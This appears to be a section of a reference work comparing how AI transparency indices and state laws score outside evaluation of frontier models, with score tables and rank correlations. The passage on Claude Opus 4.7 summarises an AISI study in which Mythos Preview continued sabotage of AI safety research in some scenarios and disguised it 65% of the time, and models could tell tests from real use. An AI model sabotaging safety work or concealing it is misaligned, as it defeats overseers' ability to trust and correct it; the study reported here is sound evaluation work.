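| California, New York and Illinois transparency reports | The extent of outsiders' involvement | 1 |
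| Illinois audit | A summary and the auditor's redacted report | 5 for the audit, but it isn't a test of the model |

Compliance alone would earn a developer very few index points for third-party evaluation. None of these duties guarantees the capabilities point or the risks point in the 2023 and 2024 editions of the FMTI, because those points require publicly available results from an outside evaluator. A company could earn them by publishing more than the law requires, as Birch did when it linked to Corvid's report.

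Under the 2025 FMTI, a developer that used outside evaluators and published only what state laws require would miss the pre-deployment point, because no state requires it to publish the evaluators' names, terms and payments. A developer that used none could earn that point, and the one for contracted evaluators, by saying so in its transparency report, because the FMTI gives credit for disclosing that there were no evaluations. Scorers might object that the state laws cover only catastrophic risks, so a statement made under them might not rule out an outside test for, say, bias.

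Signatories to the EU code have a better chance of earning points on the FMTI's indicators on the conditions for outside testing. They might earn the 2025 point on researcher access by publishing their criteria for free access, and would probably earn the point on legal safe harbour by publicly promising not to retaliate. The code's rule on access to versions with the fewest safeguards would also remove the obstacle that kept GPT-4 from earning the mitigations point in 2023.

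The AI Safety Index panel could treat an Illinois audit report as, at best, partial evidence on independent review, because the auditor doesn't have to judge the quality of the developer's dangerous-capability tests. The AI Agent Index excludes general compliance audits, so the report probably wouldn't appear in its third-party field.

SaferAI would give a company credit for the audit in its policy scores only if the company wrote the audit into its safety policy. A company that copied its legal duty into its policy might gain about 2.25 percentage points if it scored as well as G42 did for a similar promise.

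A bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) on 29 July would require an outside verifier to check each year whether a large developer had followed its safety policy, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements were consistent with the verifier's findings. The verifier would have to publish a summary within 60 days, and the developer would have to link to it. From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited verifiers. These provisions improve on the Illinois act, especially the verifier's duty to publish, which makes it harder for a developer to soften the conclusions. But the verifier would still be checking compliance, so a developer whose policy didn't promise outside testing could pass even if no outsider had tested its models.

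## Can scores be compared between indices and between years?

Readers can't safely compare a company's total in one index with its total in another, or with its total from another year, because the model, the date and the rules usually differ. They can compare companies on a single indicator within one edition. In a few cases, they can also follow what one company disclosed from year to year.

### One model under three sets of rules

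Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and the Future of Life Institute treated it as the company's flagship model in July. The grading sheet lists one outside evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model's hacking skills and looked for signs of misalignment. For the misalignment tests, AISI could run an unreleased version with or without written reasoning and read all of that reasoning. Anthropic published its own summary of the main findings. AISI could also publish independently, after a review in which Anthropic might redact material. The sheet has no information on financial, governance or commercial ties between Anthropic and AISI.

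AISI did publish an account of the misalignment tests, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It describes 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company and has to complete a whole task without human help. AISI found no case of Opus 4.7 sabotaging the research on its own initiative. In a separate test, AISI used another model to write the start of a sabotage attempt, then presented it to Opus 4.7 as the work done so far. Opus 4.7 never actively continued the sabotage, whereas Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. AISI advises caution about these results, partly because every model it tested could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

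The FMTI team has never applied either version of its rules to this model, so the FMTI outcomes below are this reference's interpretation of those rules. The two rows on the AI Safety Index are also this reference's interpretation, because that index's panel doesn't grade single indicators.

| Criterion | Outcome for Opus 4.7 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FMTI 2023, risks | 1 | An independent body's findings are public, and Anthropic summarises them |
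| FMTI 2023, capabilities | Probably 1 | Hacking is a capability, but Anthropic's summary must include a result |
| FMTI 2023, limitations | Probably 1 | Outsiders can query the model |
| FMTI 2023, mitigations | Probably 0 | The public can't use a version without the safety training |
| FMTI 2025, pre-deployment risk evaluation | 0 | Anthropic doesn't disclose whether either side paid the other |
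| FMTI 2025, external risk evaluation | Probably 1 | Anthropic names a government evaluator, though it gives no count |
| AI Safety Index, outside testing | Some credit | AISI had good access, but it covered few subjects and its ties are undisclosed |
| AI Safety Index, independent review | No credit | AISI tested the model but didn't review Anthropic's own tests |

Anthropic gets credit for the findings under the 2023 rule but scores zero under the 2025 pre-deployment rule, because it has not disclosed whether it has financial ties to AISI. Anthropic could probably supply that information easily. OpenAI says it has no financial ties to AISI, and Anthropic may well be able to say the same. Adding that one sentence would earn Anthropic the point without changing the testing or what the public knows about the model's behavior.

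It is less clear whether Anthropic would get the external risk point, because AISI may not have had a contract. But OpenAI got the point in 2025 by naming two government institutes, so the scorers would probably give it to Anthropic too.

On the AI Safety Index, all this evidence counted toward Anthropic's C+ for Risk Assessment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had longer lists of outside evaluators and got the same grade.

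The choice of model matters as much as the choice of rule. Opus 4.7 wasn't Anthropic's most capable model even at release, and thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* placed it well behind Mythos. If an index had scored Anthropic on Mythos Preview, AISI's report could have earned the same FMTI risks point with a much more worrying result. When Mythos Preview continued sabotage attempts in which the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage, it disguised what it was doing 65% of the time.

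A later model might have had no AISI result to count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, again reports hacking tests by AISI. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company launched Mythos 5.1 in September without giving AISI access before release. So the statement "Anthropic lets the British government test its models first" was true of some 2026 models but not all.

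### Why the FMTI average fell

The average FMTI score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the drop alone doesn't show that AI companies became less open, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues count 55 of the others as new and 36 as modified, split or merged versions of old ones.

Some of the revised indicators are stricter. In 2024, a developer could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for after the initial training. A developer that gave the same answer in both years could therefore lose the point.

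The group of companies changed as well. Nine companies appear in both editions, five left after 2024 and four joined in 2025. The effect of these changes can be worked out from the published scores:

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine that returned, in 2024 | 55 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 41 |

The nine returning companies lost only about 6 points on average. The other 11 points of the fall came from the change in membership, because the five companies that left had averaged about 63 and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Adding the newcomers made the index more useful, since people around the world use their models, but the change in membership doesn't show whether any company became more secretive.

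Even the 6-point fall reflects changes in the scoring rules as well as in companies' conduct. It also hides large differences between companies. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37. The Mistral model being scored also changed, from Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, to Medium 3, which is closed. Mistral did become less open about its flagship, but its lower score doesn't mean that it withdrew what it had published about the older model.

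The best evidence of a decline comes from questions that stayed the same. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its 2024 model on 1.2 trillion tokens of text, but gave no figure for its 2025 model. Wan and colleagues give several such examples, which changes in scoring cannot explain.

The 2025 scores for third-party evaluation cannot be compared with those from earlier years, because both of the 2025 indicators on outside evaluators are new. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each earned the risks point in 2024 and missed the pre-deployment point in 2025. Both companies still published some outside findings, but these no longer earned a point, so the change in score does not necessarily mean that they disclosed less.

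The scores of 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024 are not fully comparable. The indicators were identical, but in 2024 companies could add unpublished information in their own reports, and many became more open by doing so. The 2023 scores rested only on what researchers could find, so they probably understated what companies were willing to disclose when asked.

The six companies that appear in all three editions averaged 36, 54 and 43. Their order nearly reversed between 2023 and 2025, with Meta and OpenAI falling from the top two places to the bottom two. Uniformly stricter scoring would lower every score without reversing the order, so something else must have happened. Meta's conduct clearly changed, since it published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. However, the new indicators also cover different subjects, and a company that did well on the old subjects may do badly on the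 new ones.

### Half as many companies wrote reports

In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the FMTI team approached wrote reports on themselves. In 2025, only 7 of 23 did, which Bommasani and colleagues report as a drop from 74% to 30%. All seven had also taken part in 2024.

The companies that declined included Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company told the team that it didn't see itself as an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency didn't suit a business with corporate customers, and a third that its staff were too busy. The second reason is hard to accept because the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses. Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai, didn't reply, and the FMTI team left it out. As a result, the AI Safety Index covers one company that the FMTI doesn't.

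The seven companies that took part by writing their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the team compiled averaged 25. One explanation is that a company can reveal facts that no researcher could find, such as how it organises its staff. Another is that secretive companies are less likely to take part.

Wan and colleagues tested these explanations on six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable model weights or terms of use. A company gains nothing on these indicators by writing its own report, because the team could find the evidence anyway. Companies that wrote reports still scored higher, with 4.6 points out of 6 against 3.5 for those that didn't, but this gap is much smaller than the gap in total scores. Both explanations are therefore probably right, and a company that stops taking part is likely to lose points even if it publishes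 as much as before.

The loss is likely to be greatest on subjects such as payments to evaluators, which outsiders can rarely discover. IBM and Writer, the only companies to earn the pre-deployment point, both wrote their own reports. So did four of the five companies that earned the external risk point. The fifth, Anthropic, didn't write a report but had long discussions with the team about the team's draft. With so few companies, the pattern could be partly chance, but it fits what the indicators require.

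### Two rankings of eight companies

Eight companies have scores in both the 2025 FMTI and the July 2026 AI Safety Index, but the two indices didn't score the same model for any of them.

| Company | FMTI model | FMTI score | FMTI rank | AI Safety Index model | AI Safety Index score | AI Safety Index rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.66 | 1 |
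| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01 | 3 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 3 | GPT-5.5 | 2.28 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 4 | V4 | 0.47 | 7 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 5 | Muse Spark | 1.32 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 6 | Qwen 3.5 Max | 0.87 | 5 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | 7 | Mistral Large 3 | 0.33 | 8 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 8 | Grok 4.1 | 0.65 | 6 |

(One passage in the FMTI paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28. The scores above appear everywhere else in it, and the ranks would be the same either way.)

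The scores are on different scales, so it makes sense to compare the ranks. Spearman's rank correlation does this with a single number, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, take the difference between each company's two ranks, square it and add up the results. Here the squares are 0, 1, 1, 9, 1, 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 18. For eight companies, the correlation is then:

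1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × (8² − 1)) = 1 − 108/504 ≈ 0.79

That is a strong correlation. Two random rankings of eight companies would agree this closely less than 3% of the time.

Most of the agreement, though, comes from both rankings placing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the top three. Among the other five companies, the correlation is only 0.2. The overall correlation also depends on very small differences in score. If Meta had earned two more FMTI points, it would have overtaken DeepSeek and the overall correlation would have risen to 0.86. On average, companies gained far more than two points just by replying to their draft scores.

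The FMTI and the AI Safety Index disagree most about DeepSeek. DeepSeek did well on the FMTI's indicators about how a company built its model, earning 75% of the points for basic model information and 44% of those for computing. It earned only 20% of the points for risks and none for monitoring after release. Those two topics are much closer to what the AI Safety Index panel cares about, and the panel gave DeepSeek an F. Both results can be right, because a company can explain its engineering well while publishing almost nothing about safety.

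### What the correlation leaves out

The correlation of 0.79 between the two indices would be the same if neither covered outside testing, so it doesn't show that they agree about third-party evaluation. If the FMTI dropped its two indicators on outside evaluators, Anthropic would score 45 points and OpenAI 34, the other six companies would keep their scores, and the order wouldn't change. Dropping the whole Risk Assessment domain from the AI Safety Index wouldn't change the order of these eight companies either.

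Comparing the relevant indicators directly is more useful, but it cannot rank the eight companies. All of them scored zero on the FMTI's pre-deployment indicator and have the same blank result for independent review in the AI Safety Index.

That leaves two indicators, the FMTI's point for disclosing contracted evaluators and the AI Safety Index's evidence on outside testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have relevant disclosures under both, while DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI have none under either. The indicators differ only on Google and Meta, which missed the FMTI point in 2025 but had named several evaluators by 2026.

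Agreement on six of the eight companies is limited evidence that the two indices are comparable, because four of those six disclose so little about outside evaluation that almost any rule would give them no points. The indices disagree on companies that disclose some of the facts, which are the hard cases to score.

### Google in 2025 and 2026

Google's results show what can go wrong when a reader puts two scores side by side.

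| | FMTI, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Evidence | Google's own report, with changes up to late 2025 | Public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026 |
| What the indicator covers | How many parties of each type Google contracted to evaluate risks | Who tested the model before release, with what access and independence |
| What Google disclosed | Not enough for the point | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and the fact that it pays evaluators |
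| Result | 0 out of 1 | Part of a C+ |

Google had used outside testers for years, and the zero shows only that it didn't disclose the parties it had contracted. The two results alone therefore don't show that Google started using outside evaluators in 2026, or that the AI Safety Index is more generous.

Applying the same rules to both years' disclosures gives a better answer. By 2026, the public could read who Google's evaluators were, that Google paid them and that it controlled the published summary. If the FMTI scorers applied their 2025 rules to Google's 2026 disclosures and accepted its survey answers as public disclosures, Google would probably earn both the pre-deployment point and the external risk point, going from zero points to two.

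The AI Safety Index's own evidence supports the same conclusion. Its evidence on Google went from no named evaluators to three between December 2025 and July 2026, under an almost unchanged indicator. Google became more open about who tests its models, but that doesn't mean the testing improved.

Meta's case is similar, but its disclosure is less complete. It missed the FMTI's external risk point for Llama 4 and later listed eight organisations for Muse Spark. Under the 2025 rules, that list might earn the external risk point, but Meta would still miss the pre-deployment point because it hasn't disclosed payments or terms. The FMTI gave Google and Meta the same zeros in 2025, but those rules would probably give them different scores a year later.

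### Comparisons that hold up

The safest comparisons use one indicator and keep the rule fixed. Some others are useful if the reader knows what else has changed.

| Comparison | Is it sound? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies on one FMTI indicator in one edition | Yes | In 2025, some companies wrote their own reports and others didn't |
| One company's answers to an unchanged FMTI question in 2024 and 2025 | Yes | The model may differ, and no unchanged question covers outside evaluators |
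| FMTI points for third-party evaluation in 2023 and 2024 | Partly | Companies could add unpublished information in 2024 |
| FMTI points for third-party evaluation in 2024 and 2025 | No | The 2025 points don't require findings |
| AI Safety Index evidence on outside testing in December 2025 and July 2026 | Yes | A company that skips the survey may seem to have stopped testing |
| AI Safety Index letter grades in the same two editions | Only for large changes | The experts may have become stricter |
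| Total scores in the two indices | Only for broad groups of companies | Outside evaluation hardly affects the totals |

The AI Safety Index kept 35 indicators from its December edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Both additions are in the Current Harms domain, so they affect overall scores but not Risk Assessment scores. The evidence under Risk Assessment is therefore a better guide to changes in outside testing than the change in the overall grade.

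The FMTI team could make its editions easier to compare by scoring companies under both the old and the new rules for one year. Statistical agencies do this when they revise a price index, so that a change in method doesn't look like a change in prices. Applying the four older indicators on third-party evaluation to the 13 companies in the 2025 edition would require 52 scores. With two people scoring each one, that is 104 judgements in addition to the 2,600 the team made. The scorers would also have to check the system cards for outside evaluators' findings, which companies didn't need to include in their 2025 reports.
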